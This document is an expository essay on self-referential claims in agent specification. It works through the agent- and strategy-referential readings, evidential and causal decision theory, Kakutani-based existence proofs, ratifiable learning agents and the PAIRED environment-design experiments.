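The agent earns 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does. It earns 2 less if the other player defects. If the agent defects with probability *d* and the other player with probability *e*, the agent's expected payoff is therefore 2 + *d* − 2*e*.

Now the designer tells the agent that the other player will follow the agent's own policy. On the agent-referential reading, *e* equals whatever *d* the agent is considering. The expected payoff becomes 2 − *d*, so the agent cooperates and expects 2. On the strategy-referential reading, *e* equals *d̂*, the probability with which the agent actually defects, which stays fixed while the agent compares values of *d*. The expected payoff is 2 + *d* − 2*d̂*, which is highest at *d* = 1 whatever *d̂* is. The agent therefore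 defects, the other player does too, and the agent earns 1.

Dennis describes a case where each reading makes sense. In one, the other player is an exact copy of the agent and runs the same program, so if the agent decided differently, its copy would too. In the other, someone long ago chose the other player's move by flipping a coin and wrote the move on a chalkboard. It happens to match the agent's move, but it would stay the same if the agent decided differently.

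A designer who picks the wrong reading for the story lowers the agents' payoff in either case. Copies that use the strategy-referential reading get 1 each instead of 2. If the chalkboard says "cooperate", an agent that uses the agent-referential reading cooperates and gets 2 instead of 3.

### Evidential and causal decision theory

Philosophers have long disagreed about choices like this one. Evidential decision theory rates an action by the payoff the agent should expect on learning that it will take that action. Causal decision theory rates an action only by what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes it as taking the dependence of outcomes on actions to be "causal rather than merely evidential." If *w* covers only facts that the action can't influence, the two theories rate an action *a* by

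$$\text{evidential: }\sum_w P(w\mid a)\,U(a,w)\qquad\qquad\text{causal: }\sum_w P(w)\,U(a,w)$$

The standard test case is Newcomb's problem. You can take an opaque box alone, or take it together with a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars. A predictor that has been right 99% of the time put a million dollars in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Taking one box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 under the evidential formula, and taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. Under the causal formula, taking both is always worth $1,000 more, because your choice can't change what is already in the opaque box. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) uses "Newcomblike" for any problem where your action gives you evidence about the world beyond what it causes.

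In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, the philosopher David Lewis sides with those who take both boxes. He traces the opposite choice to two conditionals, "if I take one box, I will be a millionaire" and "if I take both, I won't." Both can be true even though taking one box doesn't cause the million to be there. In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, Lewis argues that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, because each prisoner's choice is evidence about the other's. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) describes a version of the dilemma in which the two players know that they reason in the same way. A causal decision theorist still defects, because her action won't affect the other player's.

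Dennis matches the agent-referential reading to evidential decision theory and the strategy-referential reading to causal decision theory. But in his framework both kinds of agent maximise the same evidential formula. He treats a causal decision theorist as an agent with unusual beliefs, because its probabilities vary with its policy only where the policy makes a causal difference.

Evidential and causal decision theory usually disagree only in exotic cases involving clones or very good predictors, where something such as a shared program connects the agent's choice with the world. Dennis points out that an ordinary warning from a friend can also create such a connection, because it tells you about a collider, so in principle the theories can disagree even about car repairs. He thinks this rarely matters in practice because the two readings usually lead to compatible behavior, though the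 twin prisoner's dilemma is one exception.

Dennis warns against using the causal diagram to decide which reading is right, citing a case of Hitchcock's that has the same diagram as the twin prisoner's dilemma but calls for a different reading. He leaves the question to future work. The two readings are for agents that take a claim literally. An agent with a good model of the speaker would not need a general answer, because it could condition on the fact that this person said these words and consider why, which was also the remedy for the handkerchief puzzle.

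The designer can also be more pragmatic than the philosophers, because she chooses the agent's updating rule and can build in whichever reading leads to the behavior she wants. When the choice makes no difference, Dennis leans towards the agent-referential reading because it isn't circular.

### Maximin as a belief

Under the agent-referential reading, an agent that accepts "the world is one of the worst for your policy" is exactly a maximin agent. When it considers a policy π, it discards every world except those where π earns least. Several worlds may tie for worst, but π earns the same in all of them, so their relative probabilities don't matter. The expected payoff of π is then its worst payoff, and the agent chooses the policy for which this is highest:

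$$\max_{\pi}\sum_w P_A(w\mid\pi)\,U(\pi,w)\;=\;\max_{\pi}\min_{w}U(\pi,w)$$

The umbrella device, for example, would give its four policies values of 0.60, 0, 0.48 and 0.12, and it would take the umbrella every day. It would do the same whether its prior probability of rain was 0.3 or 0.01. The only requirement on the prior is that it give some probability to at least one of the worst worlds for each policy, because otherwise Bayes' rule can't be applied.

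This also breaks the ties that caused trouble for ordinary priors, such as the tie that let an agent always play rock in rock-paper-scissors. When an agent that accepts the worst-case claim considers always playing rock, it believes that the opponent will play paper, so it expects −1. It expects 0 from playing each move a third of the time, so it strictly prefers that mixture, even though nobody wrote the mixture into its instructions.

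The drawback is that the agent no longer has a single prediction of its opponent's move. It expects paper when it considers playing rock, and scissors when it considers playing paper. Dennis calls this an extension of the Bayesian framework, which seems fair. The agent conditions by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility, but a standard Bayesian's beliefs about an opponent who can't see its plans would not change with those plans.

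### Regret as a belief

Dennis also suggests that minimax regret corresponds to a claim, roughly that the agent's policy is likely to incur a high loss. We do not get minimax regret from the obvious way to make this precise, which is to have the agent believe, for each policy, that it is in the world where that policy's regret is highest.

His own two-policy example against maximin, which also appears in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), shows the problem. Policy A's regret is highest in the first world, where it earns 0 and B earns 100. Policy B's regret is highest in the second world, where it earns −1. An agent with these beliefs therefore compares 0 with −1 and prefers A, the choice that minimax regret was meant to avoid.

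A larger example shows that the resulting rule isn't maximin either. Suppose the agent can't randomise and has four policies. The best available payoff is 10 in world 1 and 1 in world 2.

| Policy | Payoff in world 1 | Payoff in world 2 | Largest regret | Payoff where regret is largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| b | 8 | −2 | 3 | −2 |
| c | 10 | −9 | 10 | −9 |
| d | 0 | 1 | 10 | 0 |

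Minimax regret picks b, whose largest regret is 3. Maximin allows either a or d, since the worst payoff of each is 0. But an agent that believes it is in each policy's highest-regret world expects 6 from a, 0 from d and less than 6 from the others, so it picks a.

This agent goes wrong because it compares payoffs from different worlds. It rates policy a above policy b because a's regret is highest in world 1, where payoffs are high, while b's is highest in world 2, where no policy earns more than 1. The agent identifies the world where it would regret each policy most, but then maximises its payoff there and ignores the size of the regret.

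Dennis has a repair, which mixes the worlds in different proportions for each policy. In this example, it works as follows.

1. For each policy, find a baseline mixture of the two worlds that gives every policy the same expected payoff. A payoff of 0.5 is possible for all four. For b, it requires a probability of 0.25 for world 1, since 0.25 × 8 − 0.75 × 2 = 0.5.
2. Move probability towards or away from the policy's highest-regret world until its expected payoff has fallen by a fixed fraction of its largest regret. Here the fraction can be one twentieth. For b, the payoff must fall by 0.15, so the probability of world 1 drops from 0.25 to 0.235.

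| Policy | Baseline probability of world 1 | Repaired probability of world 1 | Repaired expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.083 | 0.050 | 0.30 |
| b | 0.250 | 0.235 | 0.35 |
| c | 0.500 | 0.474 | 0 |
| d | 0.500 | 1 | 0 |

Every policy now has an expected payoff of 0.5 minus a twentieth of its largest regret, so the agent picks *b*. For *a*, the probability has to move away from the highest-regret world, because *a* also earns more there.

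The repair is correct, but it is hard to see as a claim anyone would make about the world. To construct these beliefs, you have to work out each policy's largest regret, and by then you already know which policy to choose. A designer who is free to change the utility function can more simply subtract the best available payoff in each world from every policy's payoff there, and then tell the agent that the world is one of the worst for its policy. The worst results become −4, −3, −10 and −10, and the agent again picks b.

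Dennis proves that policy-dependent beliefs can reproduce almost any ranking of a finite set of policies that don't randomise. The ranking must put one policy above another if the first policy's worst result beats the second's best, and it must treat policies as equal if they guarantee the same payoff. Nearly every serious decision rule meets these conditions, but so do many foolish ones, so being able to express a rule as a belief is no argument for using it.

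### Fixing the engine

A better argument for self-referential claims is that they can be short and true. Dennis gives an example in which a car has broken down near a junkyard and its owner has to get to an important event. The owner has time to try one repair with scrap parts, or can instead pay a mechanic, who is certain to succeed. Getting the car running is worth 25 and the mechanic costs 5, so hiring the mechanic is worth 20. The owner should attempt a repair only if it has more than an 80% chance of working.

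Exactly one of six things is wrong with the engine, and each repair cures only one of them. The owner's prior is badly overconfident:

| Fault | Owner's prior probability |
|---|---|
| Water in the fuel | 0.9 |
| Blocked air intake | 0.09 |
| Hole in a cylinder | 0.009 |
| Worn piston rings | 0.0009 |
| Bad spark plug | 0.00005 |
| Bad timing | 0.00005 |

The real fault is the timing. The owner expects 0.9 × 25 = 22.5 from treating the fuel, so the owner tries that and gets nothing.

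Suppose a friend corrects the owner one fault at a time. Once the friend rules out water in the fuel, the probability of a blocked intake rises to 0.09/0.1 = 0.9, and the owner is as confident in a different repair as they were in the first. The same thing happens after the second and third corrections. The fourth correction rules out the piston rings and leaves the owner split evenly between the spark plug and the timing. Either repair is then worth 12.5, and the owner finally pays the mechanic.

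The friend would rather make a single statement, "you will succeed at most half the time." This has to mean that the owner will do no better even after hearing it. If the owner takes it only as a comment on the original plan, it rules out only water in the fuel, which is no better than the first correction.

With the agent-referential reading, one statement seems to be enough. When the owner considers treating the fuel, they discard the world where the fuel contains water, because the repair would be certain to work there, and so they expect 0. The same is true of the other repairs. Paying the mechanic satisfies the claim whatever the fault is, because the owner then repairs nothing. Paying is therefore still worth 20, and the owner chooses it.

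But Dennis's framework also allows random policies. Suppose the owner tosses a coin and treats the fuel on heads or pays the mechanic on tails. Even if there is water in the fuel, this policy leads to a successful home repair only half the time. The claim is therefore true of this policy in every world, so the owner learns nothing from it and the prior stays the same. The policy's expected payoff is then ½ × 22.5 + ½ × 20 = 21.25, which is more than the 20 from always paying the mechanic, and no other policy does better. Since the real fault is the timing, the policy actually averages only 10.

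The friend can close the gap by saying "if you attempt a repair, you will succeed at most half the time." Under the coin-toss policy, every attempt would succeed if there were water in the fuel, so the owner must discard that world and now expects only 10 from the policy. Spreading the attempts over several repairs doesn't help, because in every remaining world an attempt works at most half the time and so is worth at most 12.5. Any policy that includes attempts is therefore worse than always paying the mechanic.

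In this example, the claim changes the owner's decision but not the diagnosis. The claim is true of paying the mechanic in every world, so an owner who plans to pay still thinks there is a 90% chance of water in the fuel. Dennis says that the owner can now correct the underlying misconceptions, but that doesn't happen here.

An ordinary Bayesian model could do the same if it included the owner's skill as one of the unknown facts. The friend could then say that the owner's repairs work at most half the time even when the diagnosis is right. Treating the fuel would be worth at most 0.9 × 0.5 × 25 = 11.25, and the owner would pay the mechanic. So a designer can tell a Bayesian agent about its own limits if she thought to include them in its model, and self-referential claims are more useful for the limits she didn't foresee.

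Another drawback of the agent-referential reading is that it applies the claim even to the repair that would work. If the owner had correctly given bad timing a probability of 0.99, the claim would still lead to paying the mechanic, at a loss of 5. The strategy-referential reading avoids this because it applies the claim only to what the owner actually does. But under this reading, an owner with the original prior can't settle on a choice. If the owner decides to treat the fuel, the claim implies that the fuel is fine, so the owner would rather clear the air intake. If the owner decides to pay the mechanic instead, the claim adds no information, and the owner again prefers to treat the fuel.

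## When a circular claim can be believed

The owner of the broken-down car could not settle on a plan because the strategy-referential reading is circular. Yet Dennis proves that some belief and policy fit together for a broad class of claims that includes the owner's.

### Why a consistent pair exists

A belief and a policy form a consistent pair if the policy is best given the belief and the belief assigns probability 1 to the claim as applied to that policy. Under Dennis's Theorem 4, such a pair exists if the claim meets two conditions.

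- For every policy, there is at least one world where the claim is true of it. Dennis calls this unilateral consistency. "You will name 0" fails the condition, because an agent that names 1 makes it false in every world.
- The claim is a closed set. This means that if it is true of a series of policy-world pairs that get closer and closer to some limit, it is also true of the limit. "You will succeed at most half the time" is closed. "You will succeed less than half the time" is not, because success rates of 0.49, 0.499 and so on approach 0.5.

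In "guess the bit," the claim could be "the world is one of the worst for your policy." Let *q* be the probability that the agent names 0, and *b* the probability it assigns to the bit being 0. The agent should name 0 if *b* is above 1/2 and 1 if *b* is below 1/2. If *b* is exactly 1/2, every policy is equally good. The claim requires *b* = 0 if *q* is above 1/2 and *b* = 1 if *q* is below 1/2. If *q* is exactly 1/2, it allows any *b*. Only *q* = *b* = 1/2 satisfies both rules.

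To show that a crossing exists in general, Dennis defines a map that takes a belief *B* and a policy π to a set of new pairs:

$$G(B,\pi)=\{(B',\pi') : B' \text{ is certain of the claim as applied to } \pi,\ \text{and } \pi' \text{ is best for } B\}$$

A pair that belongs to its own set is consistent. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees one if the space of pairs is convex and compact (roughly, closed and bounded) and the map has three properties:

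1. The set is never empty. Some policy is always best for *B*, and unilateral consistency supplies a world for *B*′ to be certain of.
2. The set is convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. Two policies that are equally good for *B* stay equally good when mixed, and a mixture of two beliefs that are certain of the claim is also certain of it.
3. If a series of inputs and a matching series of outputs both converge, the limit of the outputs belongs to the set for the limit of the inputs. This is where the proof uses closedness.

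The proof closely follows John Nash's proof that every finite game has an equilibrium, a choice of policies where no player gains by changing only their own. Dennis says Nash's theorem would follow from his own, using the claim that the opponents play an optimal response to the agent's strategy. This derivation works with one opponent because a mixture of best responses is also a best response. It takes more work with several opponents because a mixture of equilibria among them need not be an equilibrium.

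Dennis's proof mistakenly treats a belief as a finite list of numbers, but the slip is easy to repair. A world is a probability distribution, so there are infinitely many worlds even for a single bit, and beliefs over them form an infinite-dimensional space. Kakutani's original theorem doesn't cover such spaces, but the general version that Ky Fan and Irving Glicksberg published in 1952 does. Another repair is to replace each belief with the average of its worlds, which is a finite list and is all that matters for expected payoffs.

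### Claims and agents that do not fit together

To show that closedness matters, Dennis constructs a claim that no optimal agent can believe. The claim is that the bit is fixed, that it is the worst one for the agent's policy, and that it is 0 if both values are equally bad. The bit is then 1 if *q* is above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. An agent that usually names 0 should switch to naming 1, and any other agent should switch to always naming 0, so no policy is optimal for an agent that believes the claim. The tie rule causes the problem. Without it, an agent that tosses a coin could be unsure which value the bit has, and the pair at 1/2 would still be consistent.

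Dennis rightly considers this claim unnatural, but an ordinary remark can fail too. No optimal agent in this game can believe "you will be wrong more often than right", because whatever it thinks about the bit, one of the two guesses has at least an even chance of being right. The remark breaks both conditions, since guessing by coin toss is right exactly half the time in every world. The designer would have to say "you will be right at most half the time" instead.

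Even when a consistent pair exists, a particular agent may never adopt it. In "guess the bit" with the original worst-case claim, the only consistent pair has the agent tossing a fair coin. But an agent that always names 0 at even odds is also optimal. If this agent names 0, the claim implies that the bit is 1, and at even odds the agent names 0 again. Dennis calls this a stubborn agent, and nobody can truthfully make the claim about it. The agent-referential reading avoids this problem because under it the agent strictly prefers the coin.

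A third failure comes from the prior. Dennis adds a third action to the game, abstaining, and tells the agent in effect that it will guess correctly at most half the time. The example doesn't work with his payoff of 0.1 for abstaining, because the better guess always earns at least 0.5, but it works with a payoff of 0.6. The agent's prior gives 99% to a world where the bit is certainly 0 and 1% to a world where a fair coin sets it.

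- If the agent plans to name 0, the claim rules out the first world. In the second, a guess is worth 0.5 and abstaining is worth 0.6, so the agent should abstain.
- If the agent plans to abstain, the claim is true in both worlds and rules out neither. Naming 0 is then worth 0.995, so the agent should guess.

Randomizing its answer doesn't help the agent. The claim rules out the first world if the agent names 0 more than half the time, and otherwise it rules out nothing. It would be consistent for the agent to abstain and be certain that a coin sets the bit, but the agent can't reach that state by updating, because the claim gives it no information if it plans to abstain.

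The car owner is in the same position. Paying the mechanic and believing that all six faults are equally likely form a consistent pair. But Theorem 4 allows any belief that gives the claim probability 1, while Bayes' rule allows only the owner's prior with the excluded worlds removed. That posterior can jump when the policy changes slightly, so the fixed-point argument doesn't apply to it.

A less literal agent might think that the speaker is fallible and merely less likely to make the remark in worlds where the agent's policy does well. If this likelihood changes smoothly with the policy and never reaches zero, the posterior also changes smoothly, and Kakutani's theorem guarantees a consistent pair that the agent can reach by updating. The pair may still require the agent to randomise in exact proportions, so a stubborn agent could miss it.

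### Claims that come true because the agent believes them

Other claims have the opposite problem, because the agent can believe either of two that contradict each other. In Dennis's example, an agent can stay safe and earn 1, or invest and earn 2 in a good market and 0 in a bad one. Its prior assigns equal probability to three worlds: the market is certain to be good, certain to be bad, or good with probability 1/2. Under this prior, investing and staying safe both have an expected value of 1.

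The designer can say that investing pays off more often than staying safe protects the agent, or she can say the opposite. In Dennis's formal version, the first claim means that "the market is good or the agent invests" is more probable than "the market is bad or the agent stays safe," and the second means that it is less probable. If the agent invests, the first claim is true unless the market is certain to be bad. If the agent stays safe, the second claim is true unless the market is certain to be good.

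| World | Prior | After the first claim, if the agent invests | After the second claim, if the agent stays safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain to be good | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Certain to be bad | 1/3 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Good with probability 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Overall probability of a good market | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

At 0.75, investing is worth 1.5, so the agent invests. At 0.25, it is worth 0.5, so the agent stays safe. If the market is really a coin toss, whichever claim the designer makes comes true once the agent acts on it.

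These claims meet neither condition of Theorem 4. They use strict inequalities, and the first claim is false in every world if the agent stays safe, so it is partly a prediction of the agent's own choice. An agent can still believe them because the conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

A designer who knows that the market is a coin toss can therefore say something true and still mislead the agent. She assigns a good market a probability of 0.5, but the agent ends up assigning it 0.75 or 0.25. In the example, the agent loses nothing on average from this. But with a safe payoff of 1.1, the agent would stay safe if she said nothing. After the first claim, it would invest, expecting to earn 1.5, although she expects it to earn only 1. If she took a commission on investments, she could profit at the agent's expense without lying.

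Honesty here requires more than saying something that turns out to be true. A reasonable standard is to make a claim only if she would endorse the belief it produces. Neither claim meets this standard, but "the market is a coin toss" does, and it is just as short. She could also admit that the opposite claim would have come true. In this example, that would tell the agent that the market is a coin toss, because only then would whichever claim she made come true. The problem may also arise for language models that learn from predictions about their own behavior.

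The agent can protect itself by asking why the designer chose that claim. A truthful designer who always makes one of the two claims must make the first when the market is certain to be good and the second when it is certain to be bad, so she has a choice only in the coin-toss world. If she picks at random there, the first claim should raise the probability of a good market to 5/6. If she always picks the first claim there, the probability should rise to 0.75, but the second claim would then mean that the market is certain to be bad. No way of choosing justifies both 0.75 after the first claim and 0.25 after the second.

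An agent can arrive at a self-fulfilling belief without anyone telling it the claim. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that can take $5 or $10 and searches for proofs about what each choice would earn. If it proves that taking $5 earns 5 and taking $10 earns 0, it takes the $5. The claim that taking $10 earns 0 is then true in logic, because the program doesn't take the $10, and an "if-then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Löb's theorem, a result in logic, implies that the program will find this proof if it has enough time to search. It never discovers its mistake because it never takes the $10.

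### When the two readings agree

Dennis's Theorem 5 gives a condition under which an agent can use the simpler agent-referential reading and still choose a policy that fits the other one. Let *B*(π) be the agent-referential belief for policy π. A claim "assists suboptimal strategies" if, for some policies π and π′, three things are true:

- π′ earns more than π under *B*(π).
- π′ also earns more than π under *B*(π′).
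- Yet π earns more under *B*(π) than π′ earns under *B*(π′).

The twin prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Defecting is better whichever move the twin makes, and cooperating wins only because the twin also cooperates when the agent does.

The theorem is that if a claim is closed and unilaterally consistent and doesn't assist suboptimal strategies, the policy chosen under the agent-referential reading also belongs to a consistent pair under the strategy-referential one. Dennis argues by contradiction. Dennis supposes that the agent chooses π, but that π isn't best under any belief that is certain of the claim as applied to π. Under each of those beliefs, some other policy is then better than π. Dennis concludes without argument that a single policy beats π under all of them.

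The step needs an argument. Suppose abstaining in "guess the bit" pays 0.4. Naming 0 beats abstaining only if the bit is 0, and naming 1 only if the bit is 1. Tossing a fair coin to choose between them beats abstaining in both cases, because it earns 0.5 on average. More generally, the minimax theorem shows that if every belief in the set has a policy that beats π, some policy, possibly a random one, beats π under all of them. The theorem applies because payoffs are linear in the policy and in the belief, and the sets of policies and beliefs are both convex and compact.

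Suppose the agent mixes a little of that policy into π. Because the claim is closed, the belief that comes with the mixture is close to one that is certain of the claim as applied to π. The mixture therefore earns more than π under both beliefs. But the agent chose π, so π under its own belief earns at least as much as the mixture does under its own. The claim would then assist a suboptimal strategy, which the theorem rules out.

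"At least as much" leaves a small gap in the theorem, because Dennis's definition requires π to earn strictly more. Suppose the other player's defection in the prisoner's dilemma lowers the agent's payoff by 1 instead of 2. Twins then earn 2 whatever they do, so the claim assists nobody under his definition. The agent-referential agent may cooperate, since all its policies tie, but no consistent pair includes cooperation. Counting ties as assistance fixes the theorem.

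The theorem also doesn't guarantee identical behavior. It establishes that some belief supports the chosen policy, but an agent might not reach that belief by updating. For example, given the friend's amended claim about attempted repairs, a car owner on the agent-referential reading pays the mechanic, while one on the strategy-referential reading still reasons in circles.

The readings can differ even when updating works. Suppose that in the biased bit game, where a correct 0 earns 2 and a correct 1 earns 1, the designer says that the world is one of the best for the agent's policy. On the strategy-referential reading, the agent may name 0 and be certain of a 0, or name 1 and be certain of a 1. A third consistent pair of policy and belief is to name 0 a third of the time and assign probability 1/3 to a 0. (Dennis calls this an even mixture, but at even odds naming 0 is strictly better.)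 An agent-referential agent compares the payoffs of 2 and 1 and names 0. Dennis accepts that a strategy-referential agent would need an extra rule for picking the best of its consistent pairs.

### Ratifiable policies and agents that learn

Philosophers had already studied a very similar condition. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) describes a version by James Joyce and Allan Gibbard, in which an action is ratifiable if the agent, after updating on the news that it takes that action, expects the action to have the best causal consequences. In matching pennies, one player wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. Playing heads against an accurate predictor isn't ratifiable, because if you learn that you play heads, you can infer that your opponent has prepared for heads, and you would rather play tails. Tossing the coin to choose a side is ratifiable.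 A consistent pair under the strategy-referential reading meets the same condition, except that a claim connects the policy to the world.

Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, found that ratifiability also limits what some learning agents can learn. They studied agents that keep a running estimate of each action's value and mostly take the action with the highest estimate. In their environments, rewards depend on the agent's policy as well as its action. In their example, a self-driving car tries driving carefully on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so the trial may favour careful driving. But if everyone knows that the car is always careful, they cut in front of it.

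If such an agent settles on a policy and its estimates become accurate, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the agent still takes has the highest expected reward given that policy. Bell and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Newcomb's problem. If the agent takes one box with probability *p*, taking one box earns 10*p* on average and taking both earns 10*p* + 5. Taking both is always better by 5, so the only ratifiable policy is to take both every time, which earns 5. The agent can't settle on the best policy, which is to take one box every time and earns 10.

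Several difficulties with circular claims have counterparts here. Bell and colleagues use Kakutani's theorem to prove that a ratifiable policy exists if rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy, and note that one may not exist otherwise. Their counterpart to the stubborn agent appears in Death in Damascus, a problem in which you choose between Damascus and Aleppo. Death predicts your policy and waits in the city where he expects you, and you earn 10 if you are in the other one. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with equal probability. An agent that takes the best-looking action except for occasional experiments never mixes evenly, so its policy never settles.

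Agents that can mix freely do better in some problems. In a variant where meeting Death in Aleppo still earns 5, the ratifiable policy is to go there two thirds of the time. Simulated agents reliably learned this policy if they reduced the randomness in their choices slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed a problem with three actions in which an even mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and agents near that mixture learn to move away from it. They proved that a broad class of agents never settles on it.

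Philosophers still dispute whether a rational agent should restrict itself to ratifiable policies. A designer can instead ask which restriction serves her, and in this version of Newcomb's problem an agent restricted to ratifiable policies loses half the reward. Bell and colleagues suggest that an agent could avoid the problem by learning the value of whole policies, which resembles the agent-referential reading, but they don't know how practical this is. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites their result as a reason to build agents that evaluate policies more directly.

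### Randomness and limited self-knowledge

Self-reference causes problems even when nobody makes a claim about the agent. Suppose two programs with unlimited computing power play matching pennies, and each knows the other's code. They can't both predict each other, because whichever was about to lose would switch. If each tries to predict the other by running its code, neither finishes.

Fallenstein and colleagues resolve this with a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs that can themselves query it. A program can query whether another program returns 1 with a probability above some number *p*. The oracle answers yes if the probability is higher than *p* and no if it is lower, and it may answer at random if the two are equal. For example, a program could query whether its own probability of returning 1 is above one half, then return 0 if the answer is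 yes and 1 if the answer is no. If the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 with a probability of exactly one half, so either answer is allowed.

An agent can use the oracle to compare its actions and then take the one it favors. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents always play a Nash equilibrium against one another. An agent follows the oracle even when it is indifferent, so the oracle can supply the exact mixture of actions the equilibrium needs, and the agent won't deviate from it. But different oracles lead to different equilibria, so which self-fulfilling outcome occurs still depends on the oracle. The proof that such oracles exist uses the infinite-dimensional form of Kakutani's theorem, as does the one in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025).

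*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) extends the approach to agents that predict their own actions and observations. Its idealised predictor can reason consistently about worlds that contain other agents using the same predictor. If the agents' priors give some probability to the truth, their play approaches a type of equilibrium that accounts for these self-predictions.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, instead drop the assumption that the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. They describe a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. A deterministic agent that knew everything about its own program would know which option it was going to choose and would then prefer the other, so it could not follow standard Bayesian decision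 theory here.

Their alternative applies to an agent that faces a long series of decisions and estimates its reward each time. It considers many hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. Oesterheld and colleagues impose two requirements:

- In the long run, the agent must not overestimate its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. It may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in those tests fall further and further short of the promises in total.

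Suppose the agent receives the same offer repeatedly. One hypothesis recommends the first option and promises 1/2, which the option always pays. The agent must therefore eventually estimate that it will earn at least 1/2, and to avoid overestimating, it must also earn that much on average. Another hypothesis recommends the second option and promises 1. The agent tests this hypothesis by taking the second option, and earns 0 each time. It ends up taking the first option almost every time. It never has to work out what the second option would have paid on a round when it took the first, which is the question that trapped the all-knowing agent. However, the requirements apply only in the long run, so they don't help a car owner who has to decide once whether to call the mechanic.

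## What happened when such specifications were used to train agents

Most of the theory so far assumes a solver with unlimited computing power. In practice, designers often use reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from the rewards it receives, usually in a simulator. A designer can still aim for good worst-case performance or low worst-case regret, but she has to do so by choosing what the agent practises on.

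### Letting an algorithm choose the practice

Suppose a designer wants a robot that can find its way through any maze. She can write a simulator with walls, a robot and a goal, but she doesn't know which mazes the robot will meet. *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis et al.) introduced unsupervised environment design, in which she leaves the positions of the walls, the start and the goal open. An algorithm repeatedly fills them in based on the robot's current policy, and the robot trains in the resulting mazes, which are called levels.

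Three ways of filling in the open parameters match three old rules for making decisions without probabilities:

| Method | Levels it produces | Decision rule | Proposed by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | All settings equally likely | Insufficient reason | Laplace |
| Minimax adversary | Those where the current policy earns least | Maximin | Wald |
| PAIRED | Those where the current policy has most regret | Minimax regret | Savage |

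An agent that merely believes it is in each policy's highest-regret world does not follow minimax regret, but the training in the last row avoids this problem. The levels depend on the agent's current policy and stay fixed while it tries out changes. The best available payoff in a level doesn't depend on the agent, so any change that raises the agent's payoff there lowers its regret by the same amount. This is the strategy-referential reading in practice, and Dennis links unsupervised environment design to that reading.

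It also has the same circularity. In the earlier example, policy A always earns 0, while B earns 100 in the first world and −1 in the second. An agent that follows A has the most regret in the first world, where practice teaches it B, but then it has the most regret in the second world, where practice teaches it A again. The only equilibrium is for the agent to play B with probability 100/101 and for the first world to come up with probability 1/101. The agent's regret is then 100/101 in both worlds, and no policy has a smaller maximum. But two learners that keep reacting to each other may never reach this equilibrium, and the guarantees in this field mostly assume that they do.

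### PAIRED's three learners

To calculate regret exactly, you need the best policy for each level, which nobody has. PAIRED, short for Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design, uses a second agent as a substitute. The protagonist is the agent the designer wants to train, the antagonist is a rival student, and the adversary builds the levels. Each round of training has four steps:

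1. The adversary sets the open parameters, which produces a level.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The adversary and the antagonist learn to raise this number, and the protagonist learns to lower it.

A minimax adversary can minimize the agent's score by walling off the goal. In PAIRED, the adversary's reward is the antagonist's score minus the protagonist's, so it gets nothing for a sealed maze, where both fail. It gains only from mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist doesn't.

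Of the mazes that the antagonist solves and the protagonist fails, the adversary gains most from the easy ones. In the maze experiments, an agent that reaches the goal earns 1 minus 0.9 times the fraction of the allowed time it used. When the protagonist fails, the regret is 0.91 if the antagonist needs a tenth of the time, but only 0.28 if it needs four fifths. The adversary is therefore rewarded for starting with simple mazes, and it must find harder ones as the protagonist learns.

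By the main theorem, the protagonist follows a minimax regret policy if the three learners reach a Nash equilibrium and the adversary and antagonist couldn't gain even by changing their strategies together. The proof treats those two as a single player in a zero-sum game against the protagonist.

The condition about changing together matters because a Nash equilibrium can leave the protagonist useless. Suppose that neither student can solve any maze and that the adversary always builds a sealed one. Neither student can gain by learning to walk, since the goal is out of reach, and the adversary can't gain by opening the maze, since both students would still fail. The theorem excludes this equilibrium because the adversary and antagonist could gain by switching together to an open room and a policy that crosses it. For equilibria in general, Dennis proves only that the protagonist does at least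 as well as the antagonist on every level, which is also true when neither ever scores.

### The first experiments

The 2020 maze experiments used a grid of 13 by 13 free tiles, of which the agent could see only a 5 by 5 patch. The adversary placed the start, the goal and up to 50 blocks. For each method, the researchers trained agents from five random starting points and gave each one ten trials in every test maze. These were the success rates on the two hardest mazes, both designed by hand:

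| Training method | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax adversary | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

The figures are rough, because each cell has only 50 trials (18% is nine successes) and ten trials by the same agent aren't independent. The test mazes were new to the agents, but the researchers had chosen the training settings by testing on other hand-made mazes, including a different labyrinth, so they had tuned the method for that kind of maze.

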